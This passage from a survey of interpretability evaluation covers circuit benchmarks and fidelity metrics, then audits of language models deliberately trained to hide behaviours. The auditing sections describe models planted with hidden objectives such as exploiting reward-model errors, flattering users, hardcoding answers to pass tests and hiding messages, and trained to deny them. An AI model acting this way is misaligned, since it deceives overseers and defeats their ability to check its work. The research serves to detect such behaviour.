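This can leave part of the computation outside the intended circuit. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2 and the network has three parts, A, B and C, of which only A belongs to the circuit. If A computes 3x + 2, B adds x and C subtracts x, the output is always correct, and replacing A's value has exactly the predicted effect. But B and C both influence the output, so an explanation that correctly listed them would be counted as wrong under the answer key.

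The strict version of the method adds a penalty for this:

strictness loss = Σ Loss( correct answer for b, network on b with an unassigned component from s )

Changing B alone now changes the answer, so training pushes B towards having no effect. Gupta and colleagues trained their main networks until both kinds of replacement gave the expected output on every validation example. Their collection, InterpBench, has 86 networks, 85 with circuits from Tracr programs and one with a simplified version of the indirect object identification circuit. In 11 tasks, they compared how accuracy changed as they removed components from the strictly trained networks, the Tracr networks and ordinarily trained ones. The strictly trained networks consistently resembled the ordinary ones more closely than the Tracr networks did.

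Networks with a known circuit are still small, and each does one simple task, so they have too few features to show superposition. The guarantee that components outside the circuit don't matter also depends on the test used in training. If the test replaces a component's signal with its signal from another prompt, a component outside the circuit can pass while adding the same constant to the output on every prompt. Replacing the signal with zero would remove the constant and could disrupt the circuit.

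Even the list of connections in an InterpBench circuit is less definite than it seems. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) converted these circuits into sets of individual connections and found that keeping only the listed ones could leave out contributions that the original evaluation preserved. Reproducing the original behaviour required keeping every outgoing connection of every component in the circuit, which in one network raised the number of connections from 30 to 587. InterpBench is therefore a better reference for which components matter than for which connections do.

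### Circuits found by hand

The third source is long study of a network that nobody designed to have a known circuit. Besides indirect object identification, researchers have found circuits for predicting the letters of acronyms, completing the documentation of Python functions, and completing a range of years with a later year (the Greater-Than task). These circuits are the most realistic references because they come from ordinary training. However, each takes a lot of work to find, and the evidence for it comes from ablation. An explanation method that disagrees with the reference may have found something the researchers missed.

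The published circuits also vary in completeness. Geng and colleagues replaced the signals outside each circuit with signals from other prompts and checked how often the answer still matched the full model's. It matched 99 per cent of the time for indirect object identification, 88 per cent for acronyms and 34 per cent for the Python task. Part of the gap may arise because the original study of the Python circuit tested it by restoring signals to an altered prompt, the method that lets information spread outside the circuit. For Greater-Than, they instead checked whether the predicted year was later than the first, and it was 99.7 per cent of the time.

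A high average can also hide failures. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites work by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso showing that the indirect-object circuit fails systematically on some harmless inputs. The paper also describes backup heads, which contribute more when an evaluator removes the heads that normally do the job. Whether backup heads belong in the reference circuit depends on whether that circuit is meant to describe only the network's normal operation or also its fallbacks.

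### The MIB benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing methods using fixed prompts, fixed replacement prompts and a hidden test set. Its tasks are indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 and a small network trained the same way as those in InterpBench. The largest model has 8 billion parameters.

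One track tests methods for finding circuits. Its scores start from the share of the behaviour that a circuit recovers:

f = ( m(circuit) − m(nothing) ) / ( m(full model) − m(nothing) )

Here m measures how strongly the model favours the correct answer over the answer to the replacement prompt, and m(nothing) is its value when every signal has been replaced. Each method supplies circuits of several sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the connections upwards, and the benchmark combines the results over the proportion k of connections kept:

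performance ratio = ∫₀¹ f dk

distance from the model = ∫₀¹ |1 − f| dk

The distance is a better measure of fidelity than the performance ratio, which increases as circuits do the task better, even when they outperform the full model. The leading method reached a ratio of 3.20 with Gemma-2 on indirect object identification, so its circuits favoured the right answer on average about three times as strongly as the full model did.

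Both scores depend mostly on large circuits. If circuits with up to half of the connections recover none of the full model's performance, and larger circuits recover steadily more until they match it, the distance is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. Random circuits score almost exactly 0.75. Circuits with less than a tenth of the connections, the only ones a person might hope to read, account for a tenth of the result.

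Most of the methods estimate what happens when a connection's signal changes. Exact patching makes each change separately, which is slow. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each signal by a gradient. A more accurate version averages the gradient over several steps, as integrated gradients does. Another approach learns a mask that removes as many connections as possible while preserving the output. Information-flow routes identifies connections whose signal closely resembles what the receiving component takes in, without removing any.

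For the network with a known circuit, the benchmark measures how likely a method is to rank a random connection inside the circuit above a random one outside it. Higher is better, and guessing gives about 0.5. The other columns show the distance for indirect object identification, where lower is better.

| Method | Known circuit | GPT-2 Small | Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
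| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| With gradients averaged over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| With gradients averaged over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Information-flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Attribution patching with gradients averaged over inputs did best across all tasks and both scores. Gupta and colleagues had also found that integrated gradients worked well on their own networks and that plain attribution patching worked poorly. Part of the lead came from matching the test, since circuits did better when the method that found them used the same replacement value as the test.

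The results for the network with a known circuit do not match those in the other two columns. Information-flow routes found the known circuit as well as the overall winner did, but its circuits for Qwen-2.5 were little better than random. Exact patching did worse than random on the known circuit but came first on GPT-2 Small. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching was hurt by having fewer examples, and that the effects of removing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. Because only one small network has a known circuit, we cannot tell whether its column is a better guide to how well a method works than the other two.

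A competition later in 2025 added eight methods from three teams. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) concludes that there was no clear winner. Averaging the connection scores of four methods gave the best performance ratios, including 2.43 on GPT-2 Small against 1.85 for the earlier leader. A team that dropped connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the data got most of the best distances. But its advantage was often only about 0.01, and it did worse on multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1, where its distance was 0.45 against 0.09 for the best earlier method.

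### Finding a variable inside the activations

The benchmark's other track tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular quantity. Researchers propose a simple procedure, such as adding the units, carrying a one if necessary and then adding the tens. The method has to find the part of the activations that holds the carried digit. The evaluator then runs the model on 17 + 25 and replaces only that part with its value from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry. If the method found the right place, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such replacements that give the predicted answer.

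Distributed alignment search, which learns directions in the activations for which these replacements work, did best overall, which is unsurprising because it trains on the same kind of replacement as the test. Mueller and colleagues also made a more informative comparison between sparse autoencoder features and plain dimensions of the activations, using the same procedure to select each. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite activations as a much longer list of features, most of them zero on any given input, in the hope that each feature will stand for one concept.

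Averaged over layers, the autoencoder features scored lower than the plain dimensions in all 16 comparisons, which covered arithmetic, both sets of multiple-choice questions and facts about cities. For the position of the correct answer in the colour questions, Gemma-2 scored 77 per cent with distributed alignment search, 63 with plain dimensions, 51 with autoencoder features and 44 when the evaluator replaced all the activations at that point. Some of the gaps between autoencoder features and plain dimensions were only a point or two, and at the best single layer the autoencoder features occasionally scored slightly higher. The comparisons used publicly available autoencoders and concepts that researchers chose in advance, so the features may still be useful for discovering unexpected concepts.

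A low score can also mean that the proposed procedure is wrong. Every method scored near chance at locating the carried digit in Gemma-2, and Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not have such a variable. A high score can be misleading too. In the 2025 competition, two more flexible versions of distributed alignment search raised the average score for locating a city's country in Llama-3.1 from 58 to 70 per cent. But Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible method can find almost any variable, including one the model does not contain, because the method itself learns to compute it.

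### When the worse circuit gets the better score

In October 2026, Geng and colleagues asked whether a fidelity score identifies the better of two given circuits. They used 14 tasks, ten from InterpBench and four with circuits that researchers had found by hand in pretrained language models. They compared only circuits of equal size, since a larger circuit would have an advantage.

Each circuit received a KL score on 100 prompts. To check these scores, each circuit was also tested on 100 other prompts for how often it gave the same answer as the full model, even when that answer was wrong. For Greater-Than, the test instead measured how often the circuit gave a later year. A pair of circuits counts as misranked if the one with the better KL score did worse on this test.

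They first made the circuits themselves by replacing part of a reference circuit, from one component or connection up to 75 per cent of the circuit, with random others. With resampling, KL misranked between 4.4 and 7.8 per cent of pairs in the pretrained models and between 0.7 and 16.3 per cent in InterpBench. Changing the replacement values from resampled ones to zeros raised the rate for the same Greater-Than circuits from 4.4 to 53.4 per cent. With zeros, the circuit with the better score was on average 25.5 percentage points worse on the yardstick.

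They then ran four methods that search for circuits automatically. Two were plain attribution patching and its integrated-gradients version. The other two were ACDC, which removes connections one by one if doing so barely changes the output, and Edge-SP, which learns a mask. The table shows the percentage of misranked pairs in the four pretrained-model tasks, and how much worse the favoured circuit was when the score used resampling.

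| Search method | Resampling | Average loss, in points | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 15.9 | 1.8 | 23.1 | 44.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 24.4 | 1.1 | 46.2 | 37.6 |
| ACDC | 20.6 | 0.9 | 25.2 | 39.9 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2 | 2.0 | 18.8 | 42.9 |

On InterpBench, the rates with resampling were lower, ranging from 2.5 to 16.2 per cent. Other scores based on logits or probabilities had similar problems, and sometimes all three favoured the same worse circuit.

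These results are hard to interpret mainly because the yardstick also involves replacement. A circuit can run only if something replaces the missing signals, and Geng and colleagues always used resampling for the yardstick. When the KL score uses resampling too, the score and the yardstick differ only in their prompts and in what they measure about the output. Those differences can be enough to produce a reversal. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" 0.55 and "John" 0.45. A circuit that gives them 0.95 and 0.05 ranks the same answer first but has a divergence of 0.69. Another that gives them 0.49 and 0.51 ranks the other answer first but has a divergence of only 0.007. The first circuit scores better on the yardstick, although the second reproduces the model's uncertainty far better.

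Many of the losses are also small. With 100 prompts and three replacement prompts for each, a loss of one or two points usually means a different answer in three to six of 300 trials, and some of those reversals would probably disappear with other prompts. Among the circuits made by exchanging parts in the pretrained models, 333 reversals with resampling involved losses of at least five points, fewer than 1 per cent of the pairs compared.

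The much higher rates with zeros show that zeros and resampling rank the same circuits differently. The yardstick favours resampling because it uses resampling itself. There is some reason to trust the yardstick, since the hand-found indirect-object circuit agreed with the model 99 per cent of the time, and agreement generally fell as more of a reference circuit was exchanged. The similar result for InterpBench is weaker support, because strict training used the same kind of replacement. Such training also permits constants outside the circuit, which may explain why zeros misranked as many as 70 per cent of pairs in some InterpBench networks.

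The study is therefore strong evidence that the choice of replacement can change which circuit looks best, but weaker evidence that selecting by a resampling score often yields a circuit substantially less faithful to the intact model. Geng and colleagues make a similar distinction, saying that they establish failures relative to behaviour and that a circuit can match the model's outputs without being the real mechanism.

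### Restoring the missing signals

Geng and colleagues attribute the reversals to altered context. Components inside a circuit normally receive signals from outside it, and replacing those signals may disrupt one circuit more than another. To test this, they selected 100 pairs of circuits from the automatic searches that KL misranked on both sets of prompts, where the circuit it favoured was at least half a point worse. They then restored some of the outside signals to their values in the full model and scored both circuits again.

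For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections of signals. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one selection put the better circuit ahead on both sets of prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5 per cent of the groups of outside connections was enough. Restoration corrected 49 of the 50 pairs originally scored with resampling, so a signal taken from a real prompt can still be out of place in a different one.

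This shows that the outside signals can determine the ranking even when the circuits stay the same, but the restored context may still be the wrong one for scoring. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the restored signals, which come from the full model, may carry information that neither circuit could compute. Fifty attempts also give a close ranking many chances to change, so the figure would be more informative alongside the rate at which the same search overturns correct rankings.

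The problem matters most when the score guides the search, because a program that looks for circuits by pruning, gradients or reinforcement learning will tend to keep whichever circuit performs best with the replaced signals.

### Whole components or single connections

Evaluators can also inflate a score by keeping more than the circuit they claim to test. In June 2026, Makou and colleagues compared two ways of running a circuit. One keeps only the selected connections. The other keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one selected connection. They say most studies use the second method.

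They tested this on a copying task. The model reads a series of random words in which the first five later repeat in the same order, and it has to predict the word that followed them the first time. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and repeated each extraction three times with new examples. The input words were common, rare or a mixture of both.

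The comparison used the connections that appeared under all five input conditions. In the largest model, keeping only these shared connections gave an accuracy of about 12 per cent. Keeping all the outgoing connections of the same components raised accuracy by 85 percentage points, compared with 22 points in the smallest model. The gap could be smaller for a complete circuit. Even so, a list of components that works well may provide little information about which connections between them matter.

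The search method that scores best can also depend on the size of the circuit. In the four larger Pythia models, integrated-gradients patching reached 2 to 15 per cent accuracy when it used the same number of connections as ACDC, which reached 88 to 96 per cent. But integrated-gradients methods rank first on the MIB benchmark, which averages over many circuit sizes and gives most weight to large circuits.

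Repeated extractions exposed another problem with scoring circuits by their overlap with a reference. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 per cent of the connections appeared in all three circuits from the same condition, yet the circuits worked equally well on one another's test data. Circuits for common and rare words also differed, but adding the connections found only for one kind of word helped almost as much with the other kind. To check that their method could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two separate rules, and the method found a separate circuit for each rule.

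Low overlap with a reference circuit is weak evidence that an explanation is wrong, unless the reference is known to be the only circuit that works. Exhaustive searches of toy networks have found many circuits that fit equally well. Overlap is more informative in networks built so that nothing outside the circuit has an effect. This is the main advantage of Tracr and InterpBench networks over those whose circuits were found by hand.

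### Several checks at once

CircuitKIT, a software library from the company Lexsi Labs, responds to these problems by reporting several measures instead of one. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe six:

- **Patching** replaces the signals outside the circuit with those from an altered prompt.
- **Ablation** replaces the components outside it with zeros or averages.
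- **Stability** measures the overlap between circuits found from different samples, |C₁ ∩ C₂| / |C₁ ∪ C₂|.
- **Robustness** repeats the patching test with reworded prompts, added distractions and other alterations.
- **Baseline comparison** sets the circuit against random circuits of the same size and circuits chosen by the size of their weights.
- **Generalisation** tests the circuit on a related task.

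The patching and ablation scores use the same formula as the share recovered in MIB, with the altered prompt as the zero point. Seth and colleagues ran six search methods on indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. They also counted how many of the hand-found circuit's 15 attention heads were among each method's top 15 components.

| Search method | Patching | Ablation | Hand-found heads recovered |
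|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.00 | 0.88 | 60% |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.70 | 60% |
| Integrated gradients, adaptive path | 1.00 | 0.22 | 67% |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 13% |
| Information bottleneck | 0.49 | 0.71 | 33% |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0% |

The top three methods have indistinguishable patching scores but very different ablation scores. Contextual decomposition, which follows the relevant part of each signal forward through the network, scored well on both tests but recovered none of the hand-found heads. Twelve of its top 15 components were MLPs, which the hand-made list leaves out. The fidelity scores also come from a larger circuit than those 15 components, so some of the hand-found heads may rank below the top 15. ACDC did poorly partly because the test fixed the number of components, while ACDC is designed to choose its own number of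 connections.

Comparing a circuit with a random baseline can show that a high patching score means little. On Gemma-2, the integrated-gradients circuit had a perfect patching score for indirect object identification, but it favoured the correct name only 1.2 times as strongly as a random circuit of the same size. On Llama-3.2 the ratio was 7.2. The two circuits would have looked equally good from their patching scores alone.

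Reporting all six measures shows such disagreements but does not resolve them. CircuitKIT has no rule for choosing between a circuit that does well on patching and one that does well on ablation, and both tests change the context in which the circuit runs. Agreement among the measures is not conclusive either, because Geng and colleagues found pairs of circuits in which the worse one did better on three scores. The checks are most useful for catching particular faults, such as a circuit that changes with every sample or barely outperforms a random one.

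## Language models trained to hide a behaviour

Networks with a known circuit are small, so researchers who test tools on large language models ask instead whether a tool helps an investigator discover a fact planted in the model. The researchers train the model to behave unusually, give it to an investigator who doesn't know what the behaviour is, and mark the investigator's answer. They call the trained model a model organism, by analogy with the fruit flies and mice used in biology. Like evaluators who plant a cue in the input, they have privileged information, but it concerns what the model tends to do, not which input or component produced a given output.

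### The 2025 auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which four teams of researchers investigated a version of the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku that had been given a hidden objective, to exploit errors in reward models. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers in imitation of human judgement, and the chatbot learns partly from those scores. The organisers made up 52 errors, such as giving high scores to any recipe with chocolate in it. They taught Claude about all 52 through invented documents and trained it to exploit 47.

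Claude then also exploited errors outside those 47. The only link between these behaviours was the belief that reward models score them highly, so the organisers concluded that the model was pursuing high reward-model scores. They also trained it never to admit to this goal.

Each team learned of one odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list the others. Three teams succeeded. The fourth failed because it had no access to the training data, which included invented documents containing the whole answer.

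One researcher on the best team found those documents in 90 minutes. The team gave the model a prompt about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the sparse autoencoder features that became active. Anthropic later searched the training data for text similar to the same prompt and found the documents just as well, so the team's success does not establish that the features revealed the model's hidden knowledge.

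The autoencoder did better on a harder case. Searching the data for a chocolate omelette recipe finds only other recipes, but features related to reward-model errors were active while the model wrote one. Switching those features on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. This is evidence about the model's computation, which a correct answer in the game does not provide. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and notes that a real model's faults may not come from a small set of documents.

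### AuditBench

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human players with an AI agent that has no memory of earlier games. They trained each copy of Llama 3.3 70B to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

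Some models learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. In a March 2026 summary, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that models trained on conversations admitted to the behaviour when asked on about 9 per cent of test prompts, and those trained on documents on 51 per cent. They therefore trained every model not to confess, either by having it imitate discreet answers or by a method called KTO, which also penalises confessions. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of suppressing confessions.

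The investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model in all 13 configurations and had one extra tool in 12 of them. It ended each attempt with ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any was right. The agent made 16 attempts on each model in each configuration.

The black-box tools use only text. Prefilling writes the first words of the model's answer, user sampling makes the model write the user's message, and text completion drops the chat format. In the scaffolded versions, a helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts at once. The white-box tools, which use activations, include sparse autoencoders, the logit lens (which converts activations from a middle layer directly into predicted words) and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations). They also include steering, which adds a chosen vector to the activations, for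 instance to make answers more honest.

| Configuration | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

With ten guesses, an agent can sometimes succeed just by listing common faults such as flattery, so a tool's success rate matters less than how it compares with the rate from chat alone.

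White-box tools helped only on the easier models. For models trained on documents and then by imitation, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. For KTO models they lowered it by between three and four percentage points. Much of the lead held by scaffolded text completion also came from models trained on documents, which resemble the raw text this method has models write. No tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points on the hardest group, the KTO models trained on conversations.

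Black-box tools may have done better partly because of how well Sheshadri and colleagues built each tool. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a new honesty-steering tool that uses different training examples and changes the activations more selectively. On the models trained on documents, the new tool found 83 to 91 per cent of the behaviours, compared with 35 to 39 per cent for the original tool and 42 to 44 per cent with no steering. This is about as well as scaffolded text completion did on the same kind of model. A low score for one version of a tool is therefore weak evidence against the underlying method.

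### Useful evidence that the agent wastes

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigating agent. They ran each tool on fixed prompts and gave the output to a language model. In one test, they asked the model to guess the behaviour from the output. In the other, they told it the behaviour and asked whether the output was strong evidence for it. Some tools that did well in these tests gave the agent little help. They call this difference the tool-to-agent gap.

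Part of the gap comes from agents that hardly use their tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it. Other tools distracted the agent. For example, models under honesty steering often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads.

Agents also failed to turn good evidence into the right hypothesis. One model wrote code that passed impossible programming tests by hardcoding the expected answers. Its active autoencoder features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and didn't check for hardcoded answers. The autoencoder worked much better on a model trained to criticise AI regulation. In models trained on documents and then by imitation, agents found this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8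 with the autoencoder, 14 with activation oracles and 15 with scaffolded prefilling.

An audit can fail because of the tool, the agent or how the agent uses the tool. A successful audit is also ambiguous, because reading the tool's output may simply prompt the agent to ask better questions.

### Pando and the value of an honest explanation

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tried to separate what a tool finds inside a model from what the model would say if asked. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, to answer yes or no according to a randomly generated decision tree. Each input lists ten facts about, say, a car for sale or a request to an AI system. The tree uses one to four of them, as in "yes if logging is off and estimated risk is above 70".

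A third of the models learned only the answers. Another third also learned to give the true rule as their reason, and the rest learned to give a false rule based on entirely different facts. An investigator sees ten inputs with the model's answers, sometimes with the output of one tool for the same inputs. GPT-5.1 uses this to write a rule, and GPT-4.1 applies the rule to 90 new inputs. The score is the share of the model's answers that GPT-4.1 predicts correctly.

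Zhong and colleagues proved a limit on how much any tool can add for an ideal investigator:

gain in accuracy ≤ √( ½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

Here Y is the model's answer to a new input X, D is the set of examples, V is the model's stated reason and W is the tool's output. I measures how much information W adds about Y for someone who already has X, D and V. If I is 0.02 (in natural-logarithm units), the gain is at most √0.01, or ten percentage points. If the stated reason already settles the answer, I is zero and the tool cannot help. A real investigator may gain more than the limit, because a tool can put information the investigator already had into a usable form.

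The table gives the average accuracy in per cent. RelP, which is related to the gradient method, passes relevance scores backwards through the network.

| Investigator has the ten examples and | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
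| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| A program that tries decision trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Asking the model worked best when it gave its true rule. When it gave no reason or a false one, RelP and the plain gradient helped somewhat, and the other internal tools made almost no reliable difference.

The program in the last row uses only the ten examples and takes a vote among the decision trees that fit them. With false explanations it came within 0.2 points of RelP, so an investigator could have achieved much of RelP's gain by making better use of the examples. The program does have an unfair advantage, because it was built with the knowledge that the rule is a tree.

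RelP did much better at identifying which facts mattered. Zhong and colleagues measured this with an F1 score, which falls when wrong facts are named or right ones are missed. Without explanations, RelP scored 78.4, the tree program 68.0 and the examples alone 61.6. Accuracy rose less because a correct prediction also requires the exact thresholds.

Whether a fact was in the rule accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in the scores RelP gave each fact and 19 per cent for the plain gradient, but at most about 2 per cent for the logit lens and autoencoder methods. The logit lens scores depended mostly on which fact it was, whether or not the rule used it. This analysis is closer to a test of fidelity than most audits, because it checks whether a tool's output follows what determines the model's answer. However, the models are small and the facts in their inputs are already labelled, which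 is rare in real audits.

### Models that barely show their planted behaviour

An audit can be scored fairly only if the model has the behaviour that counts as the correct answer. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, checked this in November for 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, which are based on Qwen3-14B instead of Llama. They preregistered two conditions. The model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and the 95 per cent confidence interval had to put that rate more than 20 percentage points above ordinary Qwen3-14B's.

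Only seven models passed. The models that failed were meant to flatter users, defer to them, promote themselves, favour Russia, hide messages in synthetic data and write reward functions with loopholes. An agent that reports nothing unusual about one of these models gets no credit, even though there may be little to find. Some of them may have failed only the comparison with ordinary Qwen, which may also flatter its users.

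This does not invalidate the main AuditBench results, which come from the Llama versions. Sheshadri and colleagues report that all the Llama versions showed their behaviour more often than untrained Llama, but this is a weaker standard than Kane and colleagues set. An audit that weighted each model by how clearly it shows its behaviour would be more informative.

Training can also cause behaviours nobody intended. Sheshadri and colleagues found that, on average, 11.2 per cent of their KTO training pairs contained a user's message where the model's answer should have been. KTO models then sometimes wrote the user's reply after finishing their own answer. The worst-affected model did this in 66.3 per cent of test responses before the researchers corrected the data and 0.6 per cent afterwards. They retrained the affected models and repeated all their experiments.

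### The same behaviour, trained in different ways

How researchers plant a behaviour may affect how easy it is to find, even when the model expresses it clearly. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues tested this in *The Model Organism Lottery* (July 2026) with 61 models of about a billion parameters each. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless behaviours: treating false facts about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the amount of training so that, with few exceptions, models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often.

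The success of four internal tools still varied widely between training methods, and the best method for one behaviour was often not the best for another. Retraining with the data in a different order changed little, so chance does not explain the differences. Behaviours were usually among the hardest to find when Szablewski and colleagues included them in the model's original training on preferred answers instead of adding them afterwards.

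Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 student models on the answers of teacher models that already had a behaviour. An investigator using an activation oracle identified the behaviour 41.1 per cent of the time in directly trained models and 16.3 per cent of the time in students. The rate was 5.6 per cent for students whose teachers had learned from pairs of better and worse answers. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the behaviour is easier to identify in directly trained models partly because their training data is unnatural in style. Students see only ordinary-looking answers, so they do not inherit that style.

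Most of these tests let the tools compare the model with an earlier version that lacked the behaviour. Auditors of a new model often have no such version, and the tools generally did worse without one. The models are also tiny by current standards, so the exact rates may not hold for larger ones.

Careless training can also make a behaviour harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 Pando models and found that their conversation scores had fallen to 85.7 per cent of the original model's. Retraining them on preference pairs reversed much of the damage. The logit lens's results tended to improve most on the models whose general knowledge and conversation recovered most. Across 19 models from the *Lottery* collection, the logit lens's success had a rank correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge and 0.61 with conversation quality.

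These are correlations, and the training method could affect both quantities separately. But they suggest that artificial training may not always make tools look better than they are. It may make the traces of a behaviour unusually obvious, but also damage the model in ways that make its activations harder to read. Wang and colleagues list 11 earlier studies that built model organisms, none of which fully measured conversation quality.

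### Predicting natural behaviour

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system, released in August, that looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses to real users' prompts instead of relying on planted behaviours. An AI agent then edits the prompt to find out what caused the behaviour.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B described code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, but the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 responses contained the mistake, so the original names had caused it.

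Each such experiment yields a claim that a particular edit would change the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues label the claim true if the edit changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, label it false if the change was no more than 15 points, and leave out cases in between. They then give another AI the original conversation and ask how likely the claim is to be true. If a tool explains the behaviour, giving this AI access to it should improve its predictions.

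The table shows the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each number is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor's evidence | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
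| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the predictors. More tool calls, other prompts and a second target model did not change this.

Karvonen and colleagues think planted behaviours are easier to detect because they add something out of place to the activations. If a model's activations represent submarines while it answers a question about gardening, an investigator can notice that. In the randomNum case, the conversation shows both the input names and the mistake, but not that the names caused the mistake. The natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in prose, stated this causal link for only 3 of the 479 true claims they checked.

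The test covers only behaviours that a clear change to the prompt can switch on or off, and anyone able to run the model could make that change themselves. Karvonen and colleagues barred tools that alter the prompt or the activations, because using them would come close to running the experiment instead of predicting its result. This rule excludes steering and most methods for finding circuits. A tool could also describe the activations correctly but add nothing, if a strong language model had already worked out the cause from the conversation. The result is good evidence that these tools give little practical help with this task, but weaker evidence that their descriptions are wrong.

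### Finding a secret and explaining a computation

When auditors use a tool to find behaviours planted in a model, their success shows that the tool can help find similar hidden behaviours in models trained in a similar way. This is useful to someone who suspects that a developer has trained a hidden loyalty into a model. But the tool can help auditors identify a behaviour without describing how the model produces it.

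One AuditBench behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Scaffolded user sampling exposed it in 15 of 16 attempts on one model, because when the model was made to write users' messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent learned from these messages whom to impersonate, but not how the network gets from the word "Anthropic" to praise.

Pando comes closer, because its answer key is a complete rule for the model's decisions. But Zhong and colleagues do not claim that their models follow a decision tree internally. One network might check whether logging is off and only then evaluate the risk, while another might add up evidence about logging and risk and compare the total with a threshold. If the two networks output yes in exactly the same cases, an investigator who writes down the rule gets full marks for either one. Telling them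 apart requires changing their activations and observing the effects.

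## Control experiments on the metrics themselves

Fidelity metrics often rank the same explanations differently, so the metrics themselves need testing. Researchers can test a metric on cases where they already know what the result should be. They have scrambled networks' weights, which should change the explanations. They have also scored the exact explanations of models simple enough to read, and deliberately damaged explanations to check whether the scores fall.

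### Scrambling the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested explanation methods by replacing an image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and comparing the heat maps before and after. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent of the training images. If a method gives much the same map for the original and the altered network, the map cannot describe what the original learned.

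The maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed when layers of the network were randomized. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map no matter how many layers were random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using any network. These outlines look plausible because they fall on the object.

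Adebayo and colleagues found that integrated gradients maps stayed similar as they randomized the network, but only when they ignored the signs of the attributions. When they kept the signs, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Part of the similarity comes from multiplying by the input, which gives a black pixel zero attribution whatever the weights are. If black is also the replacement value, zero is correct for both the trained and the randomized network, so this part of the similarity is not a fault.

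### Why random noise does best

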